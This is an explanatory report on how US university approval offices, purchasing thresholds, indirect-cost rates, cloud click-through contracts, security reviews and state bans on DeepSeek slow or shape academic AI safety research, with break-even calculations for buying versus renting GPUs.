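# How university compliance, purchasing and ethics review constrain academic AI safety research

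## How a university approves a research project

AI safety research is research on making AI systems behave as intended and finding or reducing the harm they can do. Companies that build large models do much of it, but university laboratories do it too, under the same internal rules as chemistry or anthropology research. Before a university researcher can rent computing power, test a company's model, pay people to take part in an experiment or receive private data, other university offices must agree. Between them, these offices protect research subjects, account for public money, keep controlled technology from leaving the country and limit the university's exposure to lawsuits.

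Much academic safety work uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Researchers train such a model further (fine-tuning) to see how its behaviour changes, or inspect its internal workings to find out what produces a given answer. Red teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful or unintended behaviour to find its weaknesses. Academics often do this on commercial models that they can reach only through the company's service. Some groups run experiments with people, including uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Others analyse records of real conversations between users and chatbots.

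### The university as the legal party

In the United States, a research grant legally goes to the university, not to the professor who wins it. According to the University of Houston's *Agency-University Relationship*, a page of staff guidance, the funder makes its award to the university, and the university commits itself to completing the project. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, divides the roles in the same way. Under *Recipient Staff*, part of NIH's grants policy, a university official assumes the legal obligations of the grant and certifies that the university will comply with them. The principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project, directs the work and answers to the university for it.

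The power to bind the university to a contract is called signing authority, and professors and students normally lack it. At a public university, this limit can come from state law. The University of Utah's *Signatory Authority*, a chapter of its research handbook, traces the power from the state constitution through two governing boards and a vice president to the director of one office. If nobody in that chain has signed a research contract, it is void against the university. A researcher who signed it instead is personally liable for carrying it out and may owe income tax on the whole sum. Private universities set similar limits through internal delegation. Under Syracuse University's *Authorized Institutional Representative*, deans, chairs, faculty and staff may not commit the university to a grant or research contract.

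A researcher who bypasses the approval process also loses the university's protection. At the University of Houston, anyone who runs a sponsored project without approval loses the university's liability insurance and legal support, and is personally responsible for claims by the funder or the people studied. Houston and Utah are warning their own staff, and neither cites a case in which a professor had to pay. But the warnings help explain why administrators care about something as small as a researcher accepting a supplier's terms of use. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) reminds faculty in its April 2026 guidance on human-subjects research that they cannot sign contracts for the university. Anyone who wants an AI service that UCI hasn't already contracted for must ask the purchasing office to review and sign the agreement.

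### The offices and what brings a project to them

These functions have different names on different campuses, and at small universities one person performs several of them. In the United States, the ethics board is called the institutional review board (IRB), and it must approve research on human subjects.

| Office | What it can refuse | What usually brings a project to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored programmes | To submit a proposal, or to accept a grant or research contract | Any outside funder, public or private |
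| Purchasing | To sign a supplier's contract or terms of use | University policy; at public universities, also state law |
| Information security | To let a given tool handle given data | University security policy, or security terms in a contract |
| Legal counsel | To accept terms that expose the university to other people's losses | Unusual contract terms, or data about identifiable people |
| Export control | To let a foreign colleague have controlled technology without a licence | Federal law, whoever pays for the work |
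| Ethics board | To let a study with people begin or continue | Federal funding, and often university policy for all other studies |

Federally funded research on human subjects comes under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that provides for review by an ethics board. The rule exempts broad classes of low-risk work. However, the institution, not the researcher, decides whether a study qualifies, according to the National Science Foundation's guidance *Research Involving Human Subjects*. Researchers may therefore have to submit a form and wait even if their study needs no full review.

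Export controls can apply even to a project with no federal money. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that research meant for open publication generally falls outside the controls, provided the researchers have accepted no national-security or proprietary restrictions. If that exclusion doesn't apply, a foreign colleague's access to the technology may require a licence, and training or collaboration can count as access. A confidentiality clause in a company's research agreement can therefore create work for the export-control office, even if the company only wanted to protect a trade secret.

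University policy can be stricter than any law. UCI forbids researchers to put patients' health information into external AI tools, and a supplier's claim to comply with the federal health-privacy law does not make a tool approved. A funder's conditions can also apply to the university's suppliers. If an NIH certificate of confidentiality protects a study's data from forced disclosure in legal proceedings, any outside company that handles the data must give them the same protection.

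These triggers affect some safety projects more than others. A group that runs a downloaded open-weight model on machines the university already owns may not need any office's approval, unless a grant pays for the work or a restriction on publication raises an export-control question. If the group needs to rent machines, purchasing and information security get involved, usually followed by legal counsel. Red-teaming a commercial model typically involves no human subjects, so the ethics board has little to review. The main difficulty is the supplier's terms, which purchasing and counsel have to read. If the company offers special access under a research agreement, the sponsored programmes office is also involved.

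Experiments with people involve the most offices. The ethics board reviews the protocol, purchasing handles any recruitment platform, and information security checks where the answers go. UCI treats AI that makes decisions or recommendations affecting research subjects as a "red flag", meaning the university may allow it after specialists analyse it further. An uplift study, in which participants act on a model's advice, seems to fit that description. A group that analyses conversations usually needs a data use agreement, because the conversations belong to somebody. This is a contract between institutions that sets who may use a dataset, for what, and under what security. The group also needs a ruling from the ethics board on whether the people in the data count as subjects.

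### What runs in parallel and what has to wait

Some approvals can proceed at the same time. NSF advises researchers to file with the ethics board when they submit the grant proposal, so that the review does not delay the award. If the board cannot finish in time, NSF accepts a notice from the board that no work with people, including recruitment, will start before full approval. The group can still build its software and test its models while it waits.

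NIH is stricter about what counts as approval. Under its *Reminder of Requirement for Certification of IRB Approval* (2026), non-exempt research with people may not begin until the ethics board has given final approval, and conditional or interim approval is not enough. According to a summary of the same title that the University of California, San Francisco wrote for its researchers, if approval is late, NIH may either withhold the award or make it with a bar on human-subjects work.

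Other steps depend on one another even though no regulation sets their order. An ethics board at UCI may ask whether an AI tool will store participants' data, for how long, and whether anyone else may receive it. The answers depend on the supplier's terms, which the purchasing office may still be negotiating. The purchasing office, in turn, needs to know whether the study involves patient data, because that requires an additional agreement with the supplier. A researcher who handles the two processes separately can end up relaying questions between the offices.

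In *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, uses an invented case to show how such delays build up. A robotics professor has money from NSF, the Department of Defense and a company. Her financial disclosures prompt a research-security and export-control review, which requires a plan for controlling access to one component and more training for the team before work can begin. A South Korean postdoctoral researcher needs separate clearance for the defence project. The university's ethics board approves his protocol in about four months, but the Defense Department's own board then asks for small changes to the consent forms, and the university has to approve the protocol again. After a year of funding, the team has barely started. The committee says the story reflects what researchers told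 it, but the case doesn't show how common such delays are.

### How much time the requirements take

The best data on administrative load come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of federal agencies and research institutions that works to reduce it. Schneider, Ness and colleagues published the results of its 2012 Faculty Workload Survey in 2014. The 13,453 principal investigators who responded, from 111 institutions, estimated that meeting requirements took an average of 42% of their research time on federally funded projects. The response rate was 26%.

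That figure covers more than compliance. Writing proposals took 15.4% of research time and writing reports took 7.6%, together more than half of the total. Administration before and after the award took the remaining 19.3%, and the most common tasks were managing project finances, handling personnel and reporting staff effort. The approvals that matter most to a safety researcher are only part of that 19.3%.

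Schneider and colleagues also sorted respondents by the kinds of requirement they faced. The 6% with few systematic requirements estimated that they lost 31% of their research time, while the quarter with the heaviest mix estimated about 46%. This 15-point gap is probably a better guide than the overall average to how much time extra compliance takes, although the groups surely differed in other ways. Among researchers who worked with human subjects, ethics-board requirements were among the most time-consuming. Just over 6,000 comments included more than 800 complaints about these requirements, though only 44% of respondents worked with human subjects.

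The partnership repeated the survey in 2018. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that the share had risen to 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week. The load was heavier at public universities and on projects with human or animal subjects, and lighter in physics and mathematics. Faculty also named agreements for transferring and using data as a high priority for change.

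All of these figures are researchers' own estimates, and people with a grievance may be more likely to respond. None of the surveys is about AI safety, and they cover investigators with federal grants, so they leave out safety projects funded entirely by private foundations. One might guess that work on downloaded models involves paperwork similar to that in mathematics, and that uplift studies are closer to psychology.

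The National Academies committee reports that 62% of the federal research regulations and policies that agencies have adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. Universities with more than $100 million a year in federal research money estimate that research-security disclosures alone cost them an average of $444,008 a year, while those with less estimate $100,202. The committee worked for four months and received nearly 200 responses to a public call for input. Its statement that researchers spend more than 40% of their research time on administration relies on the partnership's surveys, so it is not independent confirmation of them.

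The reported share of time rose by only two percentage points between 2012 and 2018, although the number of rules grew quickly. Universities may have absorbed some of the extra work by hiring staff, whom they pay partly from indirect costs, the percentage added to a grant for buildings and administration. Much of the research-security regime came after 2018, so the survey results do not cover it.

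The federal rules are still changing. NSF postponed a new edition of its grant guide to wait for a revision of the government-wide grant rules. It then published a draft that would add research-security training and risk assessments to the guide and let NSF replace or remove a project's principal investigator (Cobb, 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). Comments closed on 24 August 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown expects more awards to carry security conditions. It also warns that universities that fail to meet them face greater exposure under the False Claims Act, the federal law against false claims on public money, so compliance offices have good reason to add checks.

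### Drag or protection

Many researchers and some former officials think these controls mainly hinder useful work. Leshner, who spent his career in several federal science agencies, argues in *Simplify Research Regulations* that requirements multiply because each agency writes its own policies for complying with the same regulations. Universities then add more. The National Academies committee found that institutions often choose the strictest reading of a rule when a more lenient one would still comply, and that some small and medium-sized institutions decline research with even a slight risk. The complaint is stronger for AI safety research, because a company may release a model's successor before a university has finished approving a study of the model.

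Defenders of these controls argue that they protect people and that industry lacks them. Someone has to check whether participants in a persuasion experiment understood what they agreed to, or whether users could be recognised from a set of leaked conversations. A university has offices for this whose staff gain nothing from the study going ahead. A company that pays for its own experiments may have no such office, or one that reports to the executives who want the result. The National Academies committee, despite its criticisms, gives this view some support. It attributes heavy administrative workloads largely to important efforts to manage risk, and warns that reducing those workloads will mean managing some risks less.

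The workload surveys cannot settle the disagreement, because they count the hours lost to review but not the harms it prevented or the studies that researchers gave up before applying. The committee proposes matching the level of review to the risk of the work, as ethics boards already do when they sort studies into exempt, expedited and full review. By that standard, a months-long wait for a routine software subscription is hard to defend, but the same wait could be reasonable before an experiment that might distress its participants.

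## Buying chips and cloud time

Most experiments on large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A university group can buy a machine with GPUs, rent time on one from a cloud company, or wait for time on a shared machine that its university or a national programme runs. Buying and renting both go through the purchasing office, but they cost a grant different amounts for the same work because universities usually charge overhead on rented time and not on expensive hardware.

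### From budget line to first job

A purchase starts as a line in a grant budget, under equipment if the group wants hardware and usually under services if it wants cloud time. When the money arrives, the researcher asks suppliers for quotations, which can be informal. Under Michigan Tech's *External Sponsored Projects Procurement Guidelines*, a price list, a printout of a web page or an email that mentions a price counts as a quotation, but an invoice does not.

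The total price determines how much competition the university must then arrange. Purchases under federal grants follow the Uniform Guidance, part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2 CFR 200). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Guidance for Federal Grants*, the rules allow informal, formal and noncompetitive purchases. Informal purchases include micro-purchases, which have very light requirements. The dollar limits rose on 1 October 2025. *Procurement Rules Just Got Easier for Grantees*, a bulletin from the law firm Feldesman, gives the micro-purchase threshold as $15,000, up from $10,000, and the simplified acquisition threshold as $350,000, up from $250,000. The examples below use hardware prices from Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues' *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of how long university groups would need to train models on the machines they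 have.

| Total price | What the federal rules ask for | Example at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | No competing quotes, if the buyer considers the price reasonable | Desktop with two RTX 3090 gaming GPUs, about $4,100 |
| $15,000 to $350,000 | Quotes from several qualified suppliers | Server with eight H100 data-centre GPUs, about $250,000 |
| Above $350,000 | Sealed bids or competing proposals, and an analysis of the price or cost | Two such servers, about $500,000 |

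Universities can change these limits. The University of Connecticut certified a micro-purchase limit of $24,999 to match its state's rules, according to UConn's *Uniform Guidance*. Wayne State University's *Federal Office of Management & Budget (OMB) Procurement Standards for Federal Awards* sets the limit at $50,000. A $40,000 workstation therefore needs competing quotes at a university that kept the federal limit, but not at Wayne State. Colorado State University's *Dollar Thresholds* requires a form justifying the price from $50,000, documented quotes from $150,001 and formal bids above $500,000. Purchases on a federal grant would presumably still need formal bids above the lower federal limit of $350,000. Because the limits apply to the whole transaction, a group cannot avoid them by ordering one server in four parts.

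A researcher who wants a particular supplier can ask for a sole-source purchase, which skips the competition. This is hard to justify for standard GPU servers, since several firms build them around the same Nvidia chips, but easier for cloud time when only one company's service offers the data or model under study. Colorado State requires a request form and a price or cost analysis for sole-source purchases from $150,001. The University of Alabama's *Sponsored Project & Grant-Funded Purchases* requires the researcher to complete that analysis with the grant accounting office before any sole-source purchase above $350,000.

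UConn reminds its researchers that when they buy hardware with NSF money, the university must also assure NSF that the same or similar equipment is not reasonably available elsewhere. If a nearby colleague has an underused GPU server, someone may have to explain why the group that wants to buy one can't share it.

Once the server arrives, the group needs a machine room with enough spare power and cooling to run it. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than four times what an ordinary US office circuit carries, and nearly all of that becomes heat. If the campus has no suitable room, the group must wait or pay for building work. Somebody then has to install the software, schedule users' time and replace failed parts. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues note in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that large clusters need dedicated engineers, whom academic groups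 seldom have. Cloud time avoids all of this. Once the university has accepted the supplier's contract and approved the service for the data involved, the first job can run the same day.

The purchasing rules exist to stop waste and favouritism. Without them, a professor could spend public money at a friend's company, or pay whatever the first salesperson asked. Alabama explains its requirements as stewardship of sponsored funds, and Wayne State tells its buyers to spread micro-purchases fairly among qualified suppliers where practicable. Competing quotes can also save enough money to justify the effort, since 5% off a $250,000 server is $12,500. Quotes matter much less for small amounts of cloud time. A $5,000 purchase is below every threshold in the table, so competitive bidding cannot explain a long wait for it.

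### Why overhead favours hardware

A university charges its indirect-cost rate only on the part of a grant called modified total direct costs. According to the University of Florida's *Modified Total Direct Costs (MTDC)*, this base includes salaries, supplies, services and travel, and excludes equipment and capital expenditures. The federal definition of equipment covers items that last more than a year and cost at least $10,000, or the university's own threshold if that is lower. A GPU server easily meets this definition, so it is excluded. Universities usually record cloud time as a service, so they charge indirect costs on it.

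Most research universities negotiate overhead rates between 50% and 65% with the federal government, according to *Congress Blocks Indirect Cost Cap University Research*, an article by Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software. At a 55% rate, a group with $155,000 for computing can spend all of it on hardware but only $100,000 on cloud time, because the university adds $55,000 in overhead to the rental. A GPU-hour that the cloud company sells for $2.50 therefore costs the grant about $3.88.

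In 2024, a server with four H100s cost about $130,000, so the group could buy one and have $25,000 left. The $100,000 of cloud time would be 40,000 GPU-hours, or four GPUs running continuously for just under 14 months. The group's own server could keep running for years after that.

Small purchases are not exempt from overhead. The $4,100 desktop in the table falls below the equipment threshold, so the university treats it as supplies and charges overhead, which brings the cost to about $6,400. A group that can afford only hardware below the threshold pays overhead whether it buys or rents.

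Leased machines are harder to classify. The current regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, doesn't count the right to use a leased asset as a capital asset, so the exclusion for capital expenditures doesn't cover it. Florida's definition separately excludes "rental costs" from the base. Whether a leased server is charged overhead may therefore depend on whether the accountants record the contract as a rental or as a service.

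Excluding equipment from overhead makes sense because a million-dollar microscope does not create a hundred times as much administration as a $10,000 one, and charging the full rate would make the project that buys it pay for buildings that other projects use. The same argument seems to apply to cloud time, since a $100,000 cloud bill takes little more accounting than a $10,000 one and the rented machines use none of the university's floor space or electricity. A server the university owns uses both, but its purchase brings in no overhead to pay for them.

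Universities reply that the rate is an average, calculated by dividing shared costs by the base. Removing cloud spending from the base without reducing shared costs would therefore raise the rate on salaries and supplies. Cloud services also create work for the purchasing, legal and security staff whom overhead helps to pay. A university can waive the charge on cloud time and absorb the loss. Under the Florida definition, it can remove cloud time from the base altogether only if the federal agency responsible for its rate approves and the exclusion is necessary to avoid a serious inequity in how indirect costs are shared.

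### When buying is cheaper than renting

Buying is cheaper for the grant when

P < h × (c(1 + i) − r)

where P is the price of one GPU with its share of the server, h is the number of hours it will actually work, c is the cloud price per GPU-hour, i is the overhead rate on cloud time, and r is whatever the grant pays per hour for power, cooling and upkeep. On many campuses r is close to zero for the grant, because the university pays the electricity bill.

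Eight H100s cost $250,000 in 2024, so P is $31,250 per chip. The table uses a cloud price of $2.50 and sets r to zero.

| Overhead rate | Cloud time that $155,000 buys | Cost to the grant of one GPU-hour | Hours of use at which buying breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $155,000 | $2.50 | 12,500 (17 months without a break) |
| 15% | $134,800 | $2.88 | 10,870 (15 months) |
| 50% | $103,300 | $3.75 | 8,330 (11 months) |
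| 55% | $100,000 | $3.88 | 8,060 (11 months) |
| 65% | $93,900 | $4.13 | 7,580 (10 months) |

Over a five-year life, a GPU bought at the 55% overhead rate has to be busy only 18% of the time to cost the grant less than renting. But overhead on cloud time is income for the university, while power, cooling and staff are costs to it. If those costs are $0.50 an hour, an illustrative figure, and overhead is excluded because it only moves money from the grant to the university, the GPU has to be busy 36% of the time. The overhead rules therefore push researchers to buy GPUs that will be busy between 18% and 36% of the time, because buying saves the grant money even though renting would cost the grant and the university less in total.

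For steady use over many years, buying is cheaper than renting, with or without overhead. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, costs under $200,000 to buy, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. Overhead at 55% would bring the rental to about $1 million. The purchase figure appears to leave out electricity and staff, but those would have to be very expensive to close the gap.

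Renting is cheaper for short projects. Using eight H100s for three months takes about 17,300 GPU-hours, which cost the grant $67,000 with overhead. The server costs $250,000, and a group that bought it for one experiment would need other uses for it afterwards. A buyer also risks a fall in rental prices. If the cloud price dropped to $1.50 per GPU-hour, the break-even point at a 55% overhead rate would move from 11 months of continuous use to 18. The 2024 hardware prices are now two years old, so a group making this decision should put its own quotes into the formula.

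### The attempts to cap overhead

The federal government has been trying to change these rates since early 2025. That February, NIH announced that it would pay no more than 15%, and the Departments of Energy and Defense and NSF followed with their own caps. Courts blocked all four, and negotiated rates did not change in 2025. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling against NIH on 5 January 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *NIH Indirect Costs*. FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science associations, reports in *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) that the administration then chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court and dropped its appeals in the other three cases.

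Congress also requires NSF and the Departments of Energy and Defense to apply negotiated rates as they did in fiscal year 2024, and NIH to follow its 2017 practice. APLU, the association of public universities, compiled these provisions in *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026). The provisions also direct the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to discuss alternatives with Congress but not to propose rules that would change how the rates work. University associations designed one alternative, the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model, which would replace much of the averaging with more detailed budgeting of what each project costs its institution. FABBS reports that the model's supporters want Congress to adopt it across government after a two-year transition.

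In May 2026 OMB proposed a rewrite of the Uniform Guidance that would give agencies much wider power to end grants. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, the proposal would not change how indirect-cost rates are negotiated. A stopgap funding law signed on 2 September bars OMB from finishing the rewrite before 11 December, and the October 2024 version of the rules stays in force until then, as Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) explains.

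In early December 2026, it was unclear what would follow. The Senate's 2027 spending bills would keep the 2024 rates but not block the rewrite, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Democrats both want to extend the block through another stopgap, Quinn (2026) reports in *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule, Even if Not in Bills*. The president's 2027 budget request again includes the 15% cap.

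Under a cap, a safety group that rents its computing power could buy about $135,000 of cloud time with its $155,000, instead of $100,000. But the university would have less money for the staff who approve the group's work, so approvals might take longer. The proposed power to end grants early could strengthen the case for buying hardware, since a group can usually keep using a server it has bought but loses its cloud time when the funding ends.

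### How much computing power academics have

The figures people usually quote come from *$100K or 100 Days*, for which Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in several countries in April 2024. About 60% were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. One professor at a liberal arts college had four gaming GPUs in a desktop and no cluster. Khandelwal's team recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so people short of GPUs may have been more likely to answer.

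Two older and larger surveys on whether a shortage of computing power stops research had somewhat different results. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) covers 312 language-technology researchers who responded in July 2021, about a quarter of them from industry. In the previous year, 57.4% had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight.

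Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, found less cause for concern about researchers' access to computing power. They surveyed US researchers in 2022 from a list of about 31,000 names and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who finished were academics. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire people, and only about a fifth would first buy computing power. Lack of computing power had led 76% to revise a project at least sometimes over two years, but 43% had never rejected a project because of it.

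These results can be reconciled, because researchers often revise an experiment to fit the machine but less often give it up altogether. Researchers who have never had access to a large cluster may also not think of studies that would need one, and so have none to reject. Both surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which far more research involved models too large for one ordinary machine.

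Gelles and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between academics and industry researchers in the GPU-hours their largest projects used. Besiroglu and colleagues instead measured the power of the hardware. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, they found that groups with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other groups did. An hour on an old gaming card and an hour on a data-centre chip each count as one GPU-hour, which probably explains part of the difference between the two findings. Besiroglu and colleagues also examined 650 notable models and found that academic laboratories had built about 65% of the most computing-intensive ones in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s.

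Figures on GPU access newer than the 2024 survey are scarce, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relies on that survey. Its newer data are about money, and they show a widening gap between universities. Among 57 US computing departments that grant PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal year 2025, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A statement that "academics have four GPUs" may therefore now be too low for a few rich departments and about right, or even too high, for many others.

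### Too little money, or money that is hard to spend

These surveys can't separate a lack of money from trouble spending it. A researcher may have no cloud budget because the grant is small, because overhead made hardware the better buy, or because the university has no contract with a cloud company. Khandelwal and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, that owning hardware tends to be cheaper. The difference is easier to see in particular experiments.

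Memory is the first limit. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, so two 80-gigabyte GPUs can barely hold it. With four, a group can run the model, red-team it, examine its internals, and fine-tune it by changing a small fraction of its weights. Changing all the weights with standard methods takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, which requires 14 such GPUs working together. Many universities can't provide that even for a day. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents said their cluster did not support jobs across several machines. A safety group without that hardware can still study how fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, but it has to use smaller models or the lighter methods and then argue that the result carries over to the large models people use.

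Money matters most when researchers train a model from scratch. Some safety questions require this, such as whether a model that never saw dangerous material in training can still be taught to use it. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long training would take for Pythia, a family of open models built for research. On four A100s, the 1-billion-parameter model takes 18 days and the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes 170. A fair test needs at least two runs, one with the material and one without, and preferably several of each. Six runs would occupy the four GPUs for three and a half months with the smaller model and almost three years with the larger one, and a better purchasing process would not shorten them. Eight H100s would cut one run of the larger model to 32 days, but they cost $250,000.

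Purchasing friction affects a different set of experiments, those that need many GPUs for a short time. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and a group wants to check it for hidden or harmful behaviour while people are still deciding whether to use it. At one byte per parameter, the model needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so it won't fit on an eight-GPU server with 640 gigabytes but will fit on 16 rented GPUs with 1,280. Renting them for two weeks at $2.50 per GPU per hour costs $13,440, or about $20,800 with overhead at 55%. Plenty of grants could cover that, and the $13,440 purchase is below the federal micro-purchase threshold, so it needs no competing quotes. The group can start at once if the university already has an account with the cloud company, but otherwise it has to wait for a contract, however small the sum.

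## Signing cloud contracts and getting software approved

Researchers usually accept a cloud contract by clicking "I agree" on a web page. These click-through, or clickwrap, agreements can be as binding as signed paper contracts. Minnesota State, a system of public colleges and universities, reminds its staff that its contract rules cover click-throughs even when the app is free, and that someone with signing authority should create the account. Many AI experiments start with a doctoral student opening an account with a credit card and getting an access key five minutes later, which breaks the rules at many universities.

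### Who may click "I agree"

NC State University's *Delegation of Authority to Sign Contracts* (1987, last revised in 2024) authorizes the vice chancellor for information technology to accept click-through terms for software costing $5,000 or less. Larger purchases go through the procurement office. Employees who sign without authority may be personally liable to both the supplier and the university, and may be dismissed.

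Whether a student who clicks "I agree" binds the university depends on the law of agency, which covers when one person can make a contract for another. According to UC Berkeley, representatives normally bind the institution and not themselves, but they can become liable if it is unclear that they signed only as representatives. A student has no authority to sign for the university, so the university can usually disown the agreement, and the supplier can then seek payment from the student. If the student forgot to shut down 16 GPUs rented at $2.50 an hour each, the bill for a month would be about $28,800.

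Lawsuits against students over such bills seem to be rare. More likely, the university refuses the expense claim, or the student loses the account halfway through an experiment. The university also has no negotiated protection for any data the student uploaded. Private universities share this concern. *One Step Ahead*, a security column in the University of Pennsylvania's *Almanac*, warns staff against clicking through terms for services that will handle confidential data.

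### Clauses that public universities cannot accept

Someone with authority still has to read the terms. Suppliers write their standard terms for private companies, so the terms often include promises that a public university has no legal power to make. Bowling Green State University's *Click-Through Contracts for Software*, a policy it reaffirmed in May 2026, lists several such promises, following directions from Ohio's attorney general.

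The hardest contract term to agree on is usually indemnity, a promise to cover the supplier's losses and legal costs if a third party sues over something the customer did. An Ohio university cannot accept a liability "that is uncertain as to amount or timing", because it would be committing public money without knowing how much. The risk is slightly higher for a red-teaming group than for most customers, because the group deliberately tries to make the model produce harmful material.

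The table adds unequal liability and data reuse, two common problems that the Ohio policy does not list separately. The compromises are common practice in contract negotiations, not part of the Ohio policy.

| Supplier's clause | Why a public university objects | Common compromise |
|---|---|---|
| The customer indemnifies the supplier | It puts an open-ended claim on state money | Delete it, or make each side responsible for its own negligence as far as state law allows |
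| The supplier's home state supplies the law and the courts, or an arbitrator decides | State law may let only the state's own courts decide claims against the university | Leave the contract silent on both points |
| The customer's liability has no limit, while the supplier's has a low one | One data breach could cost the university far more than it paid for the service | Set the same limit for both, and a higher one for the supplier's data breaches |
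| The customer keeps the terms confidential | Public-records law may require the university to disclose them | Allow any disclosure that the law requires |
| The supplier may reuse what the customer uploads | Participants' data or unpublished work could end up in a future model | Buy a business or education version whose terms rule out training on customers' data |

Some universities want the opposite, an indemnity from the supplier. UCI requires AI suppliers to agree to defend and indemnify the University of California against third-party claims, since AI output can be inaccurate or infringe intellectual property. A supplier might negotiate over that term for a campus-wide licence, but it has little reason to pay a lawyer to do so for the $13,440 GPU rental in the earlier example.

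If a supplier won't negotiate, Bowling Green's chief information officer can consult lawyers and accept the click-through agreement, provided the university reasonably needs the software and cannot get a substitute on acceptable terms. The university then treats any clause that conflicts with Ohio law as non-binding, though a court in the supplier's home state might disagree. The policy covers software installed on university-owned devices, so it may not help a group that wants to rent machines in the cloud.

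Cloud companies also present new terms when a customer switches on another service, which could undo what the lawyers negotiated. Some public colleges guard against this in the main contract. In a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Click-Wrap Agreements Clause in Contracts*, the supplier agrees that later click-through terms will not bind the college and that no employee can change the contract by accepting them.

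### The security review

While the lawyers read the terms, the information-security office checks the supplier. Many US universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), a long spreadsheet of questions about where the supplier keeps data, who can read it and how the supplier would report a breach. Recent versions also cover AI. A supplier can fill in the spreadsheet once and send it to every university that asks. The large cloud companies have done so, but a small firm that rents out cheap GPUs may never have seen it.

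The depth of the review depends on data classification, a ranking of data by the harm their release would do. Public benchmark questions rank at the bottom, and health records or identifiable interviews near the top. But NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI) in Human Subjects* requires a security assessment of every AI tool before use, "regardless of the data classification level". The official responsible for the data must also approve the particular use. Free tools go through a clickwrap process and paid ones through a separate IT purchasing process. Researchers may not enter identifiable data from the two most sensitive classes, red and purple, into generative AI tools.

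The University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), has a similar rule. Under its *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban*, "All AI tools, whether free or paid, must be reviewed and approved" by the university's software review team. Staff may not enter restricted or private data, a category that includes research data, into unauthorised tools. Read literally, this could cover a safety group's unpublished attack prompts. UCI focuses on contracts, which "must include an Appendix Data Security", the University of California's standard set of security terms.

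Universities publish the steps of these reviews more often than the waiting times, and systematic figures are hard to find. The wait depends partly on the supplier, because the security office cannot assess a questionnaire until the supplier returns it. Even a moderate wait matters for a short experiment. A hypothetical six-week review would take three times as long as the two-week rental it was meant to permit.

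### Bans on Chinese models

A government ban can rule out a supplier even if the contract is good and the security review finds no problems. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and several states and public universities had banned its products by April, according to StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025). MeriTalk SLG, a news site on state and local government technology, reports that Louisiana's order names public universities, and that Texas banned AI apps affiliated with China or its Communist Party from state-issued devices. EdScoop reports that North Dakota's public university system blocked DeepSeek after several campuses noticed students downloading it.

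These rules are mostly meant to keep university data from reaching a Chinese company. That can happen when someone uses DeepSeek's app or website, but the risk largely disappears when a group runs the downloaded weights on its own machines, because the weights don't transmit data. American cloud companies also host DeepSeek's models on their own servers. Yet many of the bans are vague about whether they cover the weights.

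George Mason University's *DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks* (2025) explains that Virginia's order of February 2025 bans DeepSeek AI and the company's other applications. According to James Madison University's *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the order covers university equipment and any personal device while it is connected to a university network, but exempts students. A professor there might argue that DeepSeek's model weights, run with American software, are not an application, but it would be risky to rely on that argument without first asking the university's lawyers. The student exemption may not cover doctoral students whom the university also employs as research assistants.

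According to *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (Ewart and Nomura, 2025), the US Department of Energy prohibits DeepSeek's models, including downloadable weights, on its own devices and on any equipment that researchers bought with its money or connected to its networks, even indirectly. A safety group with no connection to the department could therefore be barred from running these models on a shared university cluster that a department grant helped pay for.

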